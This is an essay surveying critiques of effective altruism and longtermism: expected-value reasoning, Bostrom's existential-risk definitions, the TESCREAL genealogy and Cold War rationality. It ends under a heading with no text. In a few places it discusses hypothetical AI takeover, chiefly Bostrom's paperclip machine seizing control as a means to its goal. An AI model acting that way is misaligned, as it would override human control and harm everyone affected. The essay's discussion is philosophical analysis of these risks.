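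One effective altruist who replied to Lucchese's post advises people who value something besides welfare, such as biodiversity, to "come up with some way to trade off those moral goods against each other". The same writer says effective altruists don't care only about what they can measure, since they also estimate effects that no trial has tested. That is a fair answer to the complaint about measurability bias, but a critic of reification objects to the trade-off itself, and an estimate puts biodiversity on the same scale as welfare just as a measurement would.

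MacAskill has made nearly the same complaint from inside effective altruism. Another reply to Lucchese quotes him on the animal rights activist Henry Spira, whose first successful campaign was against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. The campaign helped only about a dozen cats, but it gave the animal rights movement momentum. MacAskill worried that effective altruists now feel they must justify every activity by its marginal cost-effectiveness, which would have ruled out Spira's campaign. Like Lukács, he is describing a habit of mind, but his remedy is different, because momentum is also an effect and a more generous estimate could include it.

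Counting people or hours isn't enough to reify them. The nineteenth-century campaigners for an eight-hour day counted hours to show what employers were doing to workers. To support a charge of reification, a critic has to say which relation between people a particular number hides. For bed nets, it might be a relation between the donor's wealth and the recipients' poverty. Whether that relation exists is again a question of economic history.

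### Extinction as a quantity

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods teach literature and media and came to existential risk from studying animal extinction and environmental writing. In *Calamity Theory* (2021), they observe that "rational" in this field means quantification, using the kind of probability theory that insurers use. An insurer can price the risk of fire because thousands of houses have burned, but there is no record of human extinctions from which to work out a rate.

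Their second chapter, "Probability and Speculation", deals with this step from a speculative story to a number. Schuster and Woods complain that existential risk theorists have never properly explained the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one. The difference can matter in an expected-value calculation because an impossible outcome adds nothing to the sum, however large its value. But if the future could hold 10⁵² lives, as on Bostrom's larger estimate, then preventing a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is worth 10²² lives. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a probability of 10⁻³⁰ from zero.

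This applies more to far-fetched scenarios than to the usual case for AI safety. In The Good Robot interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Woods mentions a one in six chance that AI will drive humans extinct this century, but that is Toby Ord's figure for all existential risks combined. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten. People who accept either number may be badly wrong, but they aren't relying on the difference between a tiny probability and zero.

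Schuster and Woods also find in Ord what they call a "future anterior" logic, after the tense of "will have been", in which a writer imagines the end of humanity as already past and judges the present from there. They find the same logic in the philosopher Ray Brassier, who holds that human life is already meaningless because every star will eventually burn out. Ord thinks people can avoid extinction and Brassier thinks it inevitable, but both judge the importance of the present by an ending that has not happened.

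Schuster and Woods focus most on Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Schuster points out in the interview that the definition mentions neither humans nor animals. A catastrophe could kill millions of people and fall outside it if intelligent life recovered. Schuster and Woods add that Bostrom never really defines intelligence. They cite the theorist Claire Colebrook, who thinks he has made intelligence the measure of which lives are worth preserving, without considering the violence that people who believed themselves more intelligent have done to others.

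In Bostrom's calculation, a genocide that leaves humanity's potential intact has an enormous negative value, but it is small compared with the value of 10⁵² possible lives. Schuster and Woods therefore need to reject the value placed on those lives, and their third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, draws on existentialism to do so. Bostrom wants humanity to reach "technological maturity", which they read as a state where people would leave behind their frailty and eventually their bodies. They reply that we can only care about what we can lose, and quote Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's who wrote on the ethics of technology: "Only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible."

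Brassier, who would like communists to remake the human condition, asks what is reasonable about treating birth, suffering and death as facts one must accept. The question is hard for Schuster and Woods. Vaccination has made life much less precarious without making parents care less about their children. Schuster and Woods admit that technology has helped people survive recent catastrophes, so they have to argue that security becomes excessive at some point, and they don't say where.

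Jonas's imperative also undermines Bostrom's position less than they suggest. It forbids anyone to compromise the conditions for humanity's "indefinite continuation" on Earth, and it rests on a duty to the future that does not depend on expected-value calculations. Someone who accepted it could oppose a reckless AI project as firmly as any longtermist. Jonas does deny that we owe future generations astronomical benefits.

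### The paper clip machine, and ends that hide in definitions

Schuster and Woods are scathing about Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth, people included, into raw material. They call it a "capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program such a machine. But the story warns against the same kind of reason that Horkheimer attacked, since the machine is excellent at finding means to an end that nobody could defend. Schuster and Woods do credit Bostrom with astute analyses of how hard it would be to give a machine human values. They think he underrates a prior difficulty, which is that humans disagree about values and have hardly begun to consider those of other animals.

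In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extends this criticism to other books on AI. Grba argues that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) assumes human interests are universal and free of conflict. This is unfair to Russell, who spends much of a chapter on conflicts between people's preferences. Grba also criticizes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that software with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's machine takes control as a means to its goal, because control is useful for making paper clips or for almost any other goal.

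Grba makes a better point about Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a loss of potential. The definition therefore puts nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that makes no further major technological progress. Most people would want to hear an argument before agreeing that the two belong together. Bostrom argues that such a society would forgo a vast amount of future value, but a donor who gives "to reduce existential risk", and takes the phrase to mean extinction, may never come across this argument.

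### A potential that stays in the future

Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, quotes Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ lives and then a comparison by Greaves and MacAskill between AI safety and bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent one in a hundred of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and they conclude that each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. The essay gives 0.001% as their probability of an AI catastrophe. That can't be right, since a one per cent cut in 0.001% is 10⁻⁷, and with 10²⁴ future lives at stake it would make $100 worth ten billion lives. The trillion follows if 0.001% is the reduction itself:

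10⁻⁵ × 10²⁴ ÷ 10⁷ = 10¹²

Here 10⁷ is the number of hundred-dollar units in a billion dollars.

The slip doesn't affect the essay's argument, which is that numbers like these can't create duties because nobody can know the far future well enough to supply them. What happens later depends on knowledge that people don't yet have. The essay takes this reasoning from Karl Popper, by way of *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*. Popper is an odd source for an essay that turns to Adorno in its conclusion, since the two were on opposite sides of the positivist dispute. The reasoning owes nothing to the critique of instrumental reason, and an economist could accept it.

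The essay's more distinctive argument concerns the word "potential". Transhumanists describe enhancement as endless, which raises the question of when people will stop being instruments for realising humanity's potential and start to live in it. The essay argues that, on Bostrom's view, they must wait at least until they can upload their minds, and that until then each generation is a means to the next. It connects this with Adorno's remark that "Progress occurs where it ends", which it takes to mean that real progress begins when people stop treating progress as mastery over nature and one another.

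The clearest evidence for this charge is a passage the essay quotes from the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. Beckstead considers the "ripple effects" of saving a life and concludes that saving one in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. He ranks the lives by their effects on the future and doesn't say that rich people are worth more in themselves. But his reasoning is very close to what Lukács meant by reification, because it treats a difference in productivity that arose from centuries of trade, conquest and investment as a fact about the person whose life is at stake.

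### Whether evidence and reason are neutral

MacAskill defines EA by its use of "evidence and reason". Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, an essay that draws on Adorno and Walter Benjamin, denies that either is neutral. It argues that people use concepts with a history to decide what counts as evidence, and it traces MacAskill's concepts to ideas the powerful already approve.

The detailed argument for this concerns MacAskill's long discussion of the abolition of slavery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery stopped being profitable as capitalism spread. MacAskill writes that this thesis "doesn't hold up to scrutiny" and instead credits changing moral attitudes and activists such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay. He cites the historian Robin Blackburn in support, but according to Logos, Blackburn considers his own findings consistent with a strong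 version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill also bases his account of Lay on a biography by Marcus Rediker but omits one of its main themes, that Lay opposed slavery as part of a rejection of the values of the marketplace.

If abolition might easily have failed without its campaigners, then people who change moral attitudes today may affect the world for centuries, and funding their work has a high expected value. If slavery was going to end anyway for economic reasons, persuasion achieved less. The essay gives good reason to doubt how MacAskill handles his sources. It doesn't show that reason and evidence are themselves ideological, and it relies on evidence when it finds his errors by checking citations. It also accuses MacAskill both of determinism and of giving individuals too much power over history, which are hard to reconcile.

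### A defence of means-end reasoning

Blau (2021) argues in *Defending Instrumental Rationality against Critical Theorists* that this whole tradition has overstated its case. He defines instrumental rationality roughly as the ability to choose good means to ends, and first argues that everyone needs it. Activists who want to close a factory farm, for example, must decide whether a boycott or a lawsuit is more likely to work. He thinks followers of Habermas need it more than most.

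He also thinks that critics often attack the instrumental rationality of capitalists when the fundamental problem is capitalism. The meat company in Crary's example reasons well about how to increase its profits, but the animals would be no better off if it reasoned badly. Critics should object to the economy that rewards the company for pursuing profit.

Critical theorists often argue that instrumental rationality is amoral because it can be used to pursue any end. Blau replies that people almost always have several ends, and that one end can rule out immoral means to another. Suppose a charity wants to prevent malaria and to be honest with the villagers it works among. The second aim rules out tricking them into a drug trial, even if the trial would save lives. Philosophers call such a limit a side-constraint, and here it comes from the charity's own ends.

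Finally, Blau argues that instrumental rationality can help people choose ends. Someone who wants to reduce suffering has to settle on a more specific aim, and can choose one by asking which would reduce suffering most. People may also drop an aim if they discover that the only way to achieve it is repugnant.

Blau wants critical theorists to keep the substance of their criticisms, and he agrees that they should attack particular conceptions and uses of instrumental rationality. In *Rationality and deliberative democracy* he makes a similar complaint about the political theorist John Dryzek, who defines instrumental rationality broadly but criticises only narrow applications of it. Leist (2008), who wants a more modest critical theory that learns from American pragmatism, thinks that critical theory's founders never saw the possibilities in instrumental rationality. Schuster and Woods partly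 agree. They write that no form of reasoning escapes calculation entirely, and that institutions of justice have to calculate rights and what people owe one another.

*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* offers a Kantian answer to Blau. It argues that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless some other principle determines which ends they should adopt. Blau can accept this, since he says that everyone needs instrumental rationality but not that it is enough. Still, it limits what his argument establishes, because if people choose a definite aim to serve a larger one, the larger aim has to be justified in some other way.

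### Bed nets or AI safety

Suppose a foundation's trustees must choose between spending $10 million on bed nets and spending it on AI safety research. At one life per $4,000, the nets would save 2,500 lives. For AI safety, the trustees use Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that a billion dollars lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001%, so $10 million lowers it by 10⁻⁷. That reduction is worth 800 lives if they count only the eight billion people alive now, which is fewer than the nets would save, but 10¹⁷ lives if they count the 10²⁴ people who might live in the future, which is far more.

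The trustees therefore can't finish the calculation until they decide whether it is a loss when a possible person never lives. That is a question about ends, and effective altruists have written a great deal about it, so Horkheimer's charge that people who reason instrumentally have nothing to say about which ends are better is false of them.

A more limited version of the charge still holds. The formula works whether the trustees give a future life full weight, half weight or none. But one of them might believe, as Crary does, that some of the money is already owed to particular people, and that belief isn't a weight to put in the formula. The trustees could follow Blau by treating the debt as a side-constraint and comparing programmes on which to spend the rest. They would still be reasoning sensibly about means and ends, but they would no longer be choosing whichever action has the highest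 expected value. Blau's defence of means-end reasoning in general therefore gives no special support to the view that a single sum should settle what to do.

Longtermists reconsider their goals as well as their weights. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule called maxipok, which tells people to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-run future rival it in expected value. This argument questions the goal while still using expected value as the measure. Philosophers dispute that measure too, but only studies of funders at work could show whether funders ever reconsider it when they make grants.

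The families who would sleep under the nets have no part in the trustees' deliberation. *Rethinking the Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2006) defends the concept as a tool for criticising injustice. It also reinterprets the "loss of freedom" that worried earlier critical theorists, describing it as integration through power. In those terms, the problem with the foundation is that its trustees decide for everyone, however carefully they have examined their ends. Blau's point about targets applies here too, because the power comes from the $10 million, and trustees who chose the nets out of sympathy, without calculating, would have just as much of it.

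## The TESCREAL critique: a history that runs through eugenics

Schuster and Woods repeat the complaint that Bostrom made intelligence the measure of which lives are worth preserving. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, give the historical background to that complaint in an April 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They ask why so many companies are trying to build AGI, and they trace the ambition through transhumanism to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America.

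### Seven ideologies and a common ancestor

The paper's acronym, TESCREAL, stands for seven ideologies. Globaia's digest of the paper dates them as follows.

| Ideology | Date | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by free markets |
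| Singularitarianism | 1991 (the word) | Self-improving AI will surpass people and transform history |
| Cosmism | 2010 | Posthuman descendants, some of them digital, should spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, using probability theory and a knowledge of biases |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
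| Longtermism | late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes. Cosmism is the programme of Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence".

Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sets out Gebru and Torres's four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. All seven have roots in transhumanism, and many of the same people belong to several of them. Their followers promise paradise and warn of apocalypse, often from the same technology. Discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are common among these followers. A few very rich people, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, have put tens of billions of dollars into the seven.

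Eugenics came in two waves. In the first, Francis Galton and his successors wanted to improve the human stock by getting people with desirable traits to have more children (positive eugenics) and stopping people they considered unfit from having any (negative eugenics). This wave had faded by the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this and offer the TESCREAL bundle as their example.

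Gebru and Torres also criticise what the race for AGI does now. Companies build "unscoped" systems, meant for any task. Engineers can't design proper tests for a product without knowing what it is for, so Gebru and Torres consider such systems unsafe. The systems also consume a great deal of energy, and their makers often don't know what is in the training data. Talk of extinction lets a company call itself a safety organisation while it avoids responsibility for the workers and users it harms. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope instead.

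That recommendation doesn't depend on the history. A hospital regulator who had never heard of Galton could insist on a program that only reads X-rays, because it can fail in fewer ways. Evaluators can test a general model separately for each use, but only for the uses that somebody has thought of.

### How well the line of descent holds

The word "transhumanism" has a solid link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word, and Seen & Unseen confirms that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's digest says Huxley developed transhumanism during that presidency, but it also dates his essay to 1957, two years before the presidency began. The error hardly affects the link, because Huxley promoted eugenics for much of his life.

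The next link in the history, from Huxley to the extropians, is weaker. Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, three decades after Huxley's essay. His circle wanted individuals and markets to steer the future, while the most notorious eugenicists had wanted the state to decide who could have children. Gebru and Torres explain this difference by saying that the second wave of eugenics leaves improvement to choice. But forced sterilisation is a large part of why people condemn eugenics. A voluntary programme to make people healthier and cleverer may still be objectionable, but not for that reason.

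The charge therefore depends heavily on whether the prejudices survived too. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Other members worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis. Gebru and Torres also point out that Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. But Bostrom set the worry aside, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. His article is therefore much weaker evidence than the mailing list that the prejudices survived.

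DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing the paper, claims that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI because of its eugenic roots. Quotations from prominent people can't establish this, because they don't show whether these attitudes are more common there than in, say, investment banking or academic psychology, or whether members got them from this tradition rather than from the society around them.

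The link from transhumanism to AGI is well documented. Goertzel took part in Extropian circles, co-authored the first book on AGI and wanted to create a "transhuman" AGI. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s and later founded the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The link from transhumanism to effective altruism is partial, because GiveWell and Singer's writing on famine had other origins.

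In *TESCREAL*, an entry for an Oxford reference work, Torres has since added nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as another root. That may well be right, but it also makes eugenics one of several roots, so a critic who blames a present attitude on the eugenicists has to explain why it came from them rather than from another root.

### Where expected value comes in

Expected value plays a small part in this history. In Globaia's digest it appears with longtermism and Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. The digest also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying we may "simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first hundred or even thousand years. The fuller sentence includes the qualifier "in the first instance often", which makes it a rule of thumb for comparing actions, not a licence to disregard everyone now alive.

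Torres's deeper objection is to how the TESCREAL worldview values people. In ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, an interview with the journalist Doug Henwood, Torres says that this worldview treats people as containers of value, so that more people means more value. This is an old objection to total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. The objection concerns the values vᵢ in the formula. A donor could reject the idea of people as containers, count only harms to those now alive, and still multiply by probabilities.

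One episode does link expected-value reasoning to something like eugenics. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people called PELTIV, or "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist whom the paper quotes, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and candidates needed an IQ of at least 120 to gain any. People working on poverty or climate change scored low, and people working on AI scored highest. Testing PELTIV did not mean adopting it, and Cremer was describing a measure of people's value to a cause, not their right to live or have children. Still, somebody at the movement's central organisation thought that IQ belonged in the estimate. Beckstead had ranked lives in rich and poor countries by their effects on the future, and PELTIV applied the same idea to individuals.

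The expected-value formula can't have come from eugenics, because Christiaan Huygens published a treatise on expected winnings in games of chance in 1657 and Galton didn't coin the word "eugenics" until 1883. Jaiswal's summary and Globaia's digest name eugenicists and transhumanists as the ancestors, and neither mentions the Cold War or RAND.

### Could astronomical stakes excuse an atrocity?

Torres also makes an argument that doesn't depend on longtermism's history, in two essays from 2021, one in Aeon and the other, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in Current Affairs. Bostrom had written that the world wars, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza were tragic for the people affected but "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole. Torres asks what follows if someone believes this and acts on it.

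Under expected-value reasoning, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can be worth as much as saving millions of lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that 10¹⁸ beings might live if humanity never leaves the Earth. Torres puts civilian deaths in the Second World War at 40 million. Dividing the deaths by the future lives gives 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so raising humanity's chance of having that future by one in 25 billion would be worth as much as saving all those civilians. Torres also imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point when 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, which is also worth a million lives in expectation. Torres says that, on their view, they would have to flip a coin.

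Torres concludes that longtermism gives its followers a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise atrocities, and that it has all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. The argument better supports the claim that longtermism could lead people to dismiss atrocities than the claim that it could lead them to commit them. If the far future outweighs everything else, a famine or flood that leaves civilisation standing will rank low as a priority. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of research on existential risk, has said that climate change will not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario.

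Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that longtermism gives people more reason to worry about the climate. Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe. If that means extinction, it comes to eight million expected deaths among people alive today, not counting their descendants. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more dangerous. Brennan regards that as a disagreement mainly about facts rather than philosophy. The reply rebuts the claim that longtermists must be indifferent to warming, but it doesn't address the concern that they may neglect the victims of disasters that nobody expects to end civilisation.

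Longtermists appeal to side-constraints to rule out atrocities. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill first argue that the options with the best far-future effects are the best ones overall. To get from there to what people ought to do, they add a premise about cases where the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious side-constraint applies. Giving money to AI safety instead of bed nets meets these conditions, but their conclusion doesn't cover killing people, because a serious side-constraint applies.

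Torres can take the objection further, because many philosophers who believe in side-constraints think they give way when enough is at stake. Suppose it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five people, but permissible to do so to save a million. If 10¹⁸ lives are at stake, an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves a million lives in expectation, so the constraint would give way whenever someone could make such a small reduction seem plausible. A longtermist can avoid this by making the constraint absolute, or by ruling that tiny probabilities of saving people don't count towards the threshold. Both answers are reasonable, but either one means that the longtermist no longer chooses the action with the highest expected value in the cases Torres fears.

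Longtermists can also answer this objection with expected-value reasoning itself. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres's two essays, counts the permanent, worldwide establishment of a harmful ideology or an unjust institution as an existential risk. A regime that massacred people for the sake of the future would be a plausible example, so longtermists would have reason to prevent it. This is less reassuring if a fanatic does the calculation, because a fanatic would expect the regime to turn out well.

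Brennan mainly objects that Torres has found no longtermist acting on these thought experiments. Philosophers who discuss sacrificing people for a minute reduction in risk mostly treat the result as a paradox to solve. Many effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when its conclusion is monstrous. Brennan admits that they find it hard to say what principle determines where they stop, and that the subject makes them uncomfortable. Torres's argument gives them good reason to be uncomfortable, because it identifies what unconstrained expected-value reasoning would permit, though it doesn't show that longtermists have done any of it.

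### Making transhumanism respectable

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, makes the more political charge that EA is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarianism had come to embarrass transhumanists who wanted academics and governments to take them seriously. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", accept government action and promise that new technologies would be safe and fairly shared. Gleiberman coins the word "transhumanitarianism" for the resulting practice of presenting transhumanist aims as a way of saving lives.

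The appeals for money that Gleiberman quotes are the best evidence in any of these histories that transhumanists compared causes by the good done per dollar before effective altruism (EA) existed. In 2002, nine years before EA had a name, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was asking whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. He added that even if donors had to choose between curing ageing and feeding the starving, the cure would add more healthy years. MacAskill later used the same reasoning to compare blindness and AIDS in QALYs. However, GiveWell could have reached this method independently, since health economists had been using it for decades.

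Gleiberman thinks the turn to safety was part of the strategy. Yudkowsky's project of bringing about a good Singularity became an effort to make AI safe, and warnings of catastrophe helped put the technology on governments' agendas. Gleiberman calls this inoculation, which means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. Hughes's advice shows that some transhumanists thought about their public image. But people also start talking about danger because they have come to believe in it, and Gleiberman's theory makes it hard to tell strategy from sincere belief, since it counts both enthusiasm and alarm as promotion. Yudkowsky, a leading transhumanist, has since demanded an end to the research, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote it.

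### The people who don't fit

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres places "doomers" and "accelerationists" in the same community, with moderates between them such as the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause. That community therefore includes both the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop it by force.

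Brennan partly agrees. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know about transhumanism will miss these shared assumptions. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on very little, though a medieval peasant would notice that both want voters to choose their leaders and think the law should apply to everyone. But Brennan objects that Torres treats premises common in a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part, and writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies must accept the rest.

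Hughes also objected, in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh, calling the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. As a transhumanist, he has an obvious interest in the matter, but he is also a counterexample, because he spent years attacking the libertarianism that Gebru and Torres associate with the movement's beginnings.

A harder case is a safety researcher who isn't a transhumanist. Suppose she thinks people should stay biological, gives no weight to lives that may never begin, and wants governments to halt the training of more powerful models because one of them might kill the eight billion people now alive. Gebru and Torres can answer this case, because they say that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race for AGI even though not everyone who works towards it holds them. On that reading, the researcher is outside the bundle, and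 its faults are no objection to her argument.

They also say that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these views. If that applies to the researcher, it is hard to see how she could show that she was not in the bundle. Gebru came close to this reasoning in May 2023, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote about "rogue AI". According to People of Color in Tech (2023), Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle and was "prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom". Those citations show what Bengio had been reading, but not that he wanted a posthuman future or was wrong about rogue AI.

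Torres is an awkward case too. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate. These views on policy and risk are much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's. But Yudkowsky still hopes for an eventual posthuman civilisation among the stars, while Torres wants humility, lower birthrates and an end to economic growth.

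Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters more than speed, even though he calculated that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. If a civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of surviving by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 10⁹, or ten million years, of its existence, so even a convinced longtermist should accept a delay of up to that length for that improvement. People with the same values and method can therefore disagree about whether to build AGI quickly, slowly or not at all, because the answer depends on how dangerous it is and how much safer waiting would make it.

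One part of the critique does apply to the researcher who is not a transhumanist. Gebru and Torres argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid blame for the harm they do now, and a company might use her warnings this way even if she were sincere. This argument is close to Crary's charge of moral cover, and the evidence for it would likewise have to come from the companies' conduct, regardless of what Huxley believed.

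Torres had earlier described existential risk research as more varied. With SJ Beard, a researcher at Cambridge, Torres wrote a history of the field called *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), after Bostrom's phrase. It describes three successive research paradigms. Transhumanists with a utopian faith in technology built the first. The second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism, and the third out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The TESCREAL bundle describes the first two well, but people who came to existential risk from studying floods or fragile food supplies need not share any of its seven beliefs. A critic who calls the whole field TESCREAL overlooks them.

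### The concept since 2024

Before the TESCREAL paper came out, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) already listed the acronym among the standing criticisms that AI ethics researchers make of AI alignment researchers. It reports that some critics trace every concern about alignment to eugenics. The TESCREAL paper's careful passages don't support a claim that broad, but this is the version that spreads most easily.

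Later writers have tended to cite the genealogy without re-examining it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) relies on Gebru and Torres for the eugenic roots of AI safety and infers that the field's neglect of anti-Black racism is no accident. Its evidence of that neglect, however, comes from a survey of conference papers and does not depend on the genealogy.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument, that AI companies use longtermist ethics to justify sacrifices in the present for the sake of a greater tomorrow. It cites Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is a form of murder. But the deaths Andreessen has in mind are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and most of the people he wants to save are alive now or soon will be, so his argument doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future lives. It is an ordinary and very optimistic claim about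 medicine and road safety. Its flaw is that it leaves out the people AI might kill, and calling it longtermist makes that flaw harder to see.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) avoids this difficulty by defining its target as a belief instead of a community. The "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is the belief that technology drives social change, that this change is progress, and that technical solutions are better than any others. Longtermism can support the doctrine, through the argument that AGI is necessary for humanity's future, or provide reasons against it, through warnings of extinction. A critic of the doctrine can therefore oppose an executive's faith in technology and still agree with the safety researcher who wants the executive to stop.

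## The claimed descent from Cold War strategic analysis

Some critics think effective altruists inherited their habits of calculation from Cold War strategists. This history of expected-value reasoning begins in the late 1940s, when the US armed forces were paying mathematicians and economists to work out how to supply troops, fight wars and deter enemies. The critics have written far less about it than Gebru and Torres have about eugenics, and they hardly mention the best-documented connection, which is through health economics.

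### What Cold War rationality was

The idea of "Cold War rationality" comes from a working group at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, whose six members included Lorraine Daston and Paul Erickson. They use the term for a loose collection of methods, including game theory, operations research, systems analysis and Bayesian decision theory, that American researchers hoped would unify the human sciences. They date it from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 to the early 1980s. By then it had lost much of its prestige, partly because of the American defeat in Vietnam.

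*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, a history published in 2013, describes a new picture of rationality, which Harvard University's page on the book calls "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". In this picture, a person or a machine reaches the right answer by applying fixed rules. Earlier writers had expected a reasonable person to judge when a rule applied and when to make an exception.

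In 1947, while working for the Air Force, George Dantzig devised the simplex method, a procedure for finding the cheapest combination of things that meets a set of requirements. In a review of a book on the period, the programmer and writer Kun (2026) recounts that a team of human "computers" tested the method by working out the cheapest adequate diet, which took them 120 person-days. Nobody on the team needed to know anything about food. Military planners had similar problems, such as how to supply Berlin by air.

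Much of this work was done at RAND, which the Air Force set up after the Second World War. RAND's analysts compared whole weapons systems by cost and effect. If two bomber fleets could destroy the same targets, the analysts asked which was cheaper, counting bases, tankers and crews. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought in RAND economists, including Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, to make the armed services defend their budgets in these terms.

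Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, focuses on game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in a 1944 book. Amadae distinguishes the theory's account of strategic rationality, in which each player competes with the others for its own ends, from its account of expected utility, which ranks all outcomes, including gambles, on a single scale. For example, a traveller who prefers London to Singapore and Singapore to Cairo must also be able to choose between a certain trip to Singapore and a ticket with a 20% chance of London and an 80% chance of Cairo.

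Amadae objects that people can follow these rules without understanding the problem. An analyst or a computer can find the recommended move in a nuclear crisis without understanding what a nuclear war would be like. Amadae thinks this helped officials prepare for wars that would have defeated any purpose for fighting them. When social scientists applied the same method to government, they came to treat governing as a technical matter of setting the right incentives, with no place for the public deliberation that Habermas defends.

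Horkheimer had made a similar complaint in 1947, before RAND was an independent organisation, and thought the narrowing of reason had begun centuries earlier. If he was right, the strategists gave mathematical form to a way of thinking that was already common.

### Who applies this history to effective altruism

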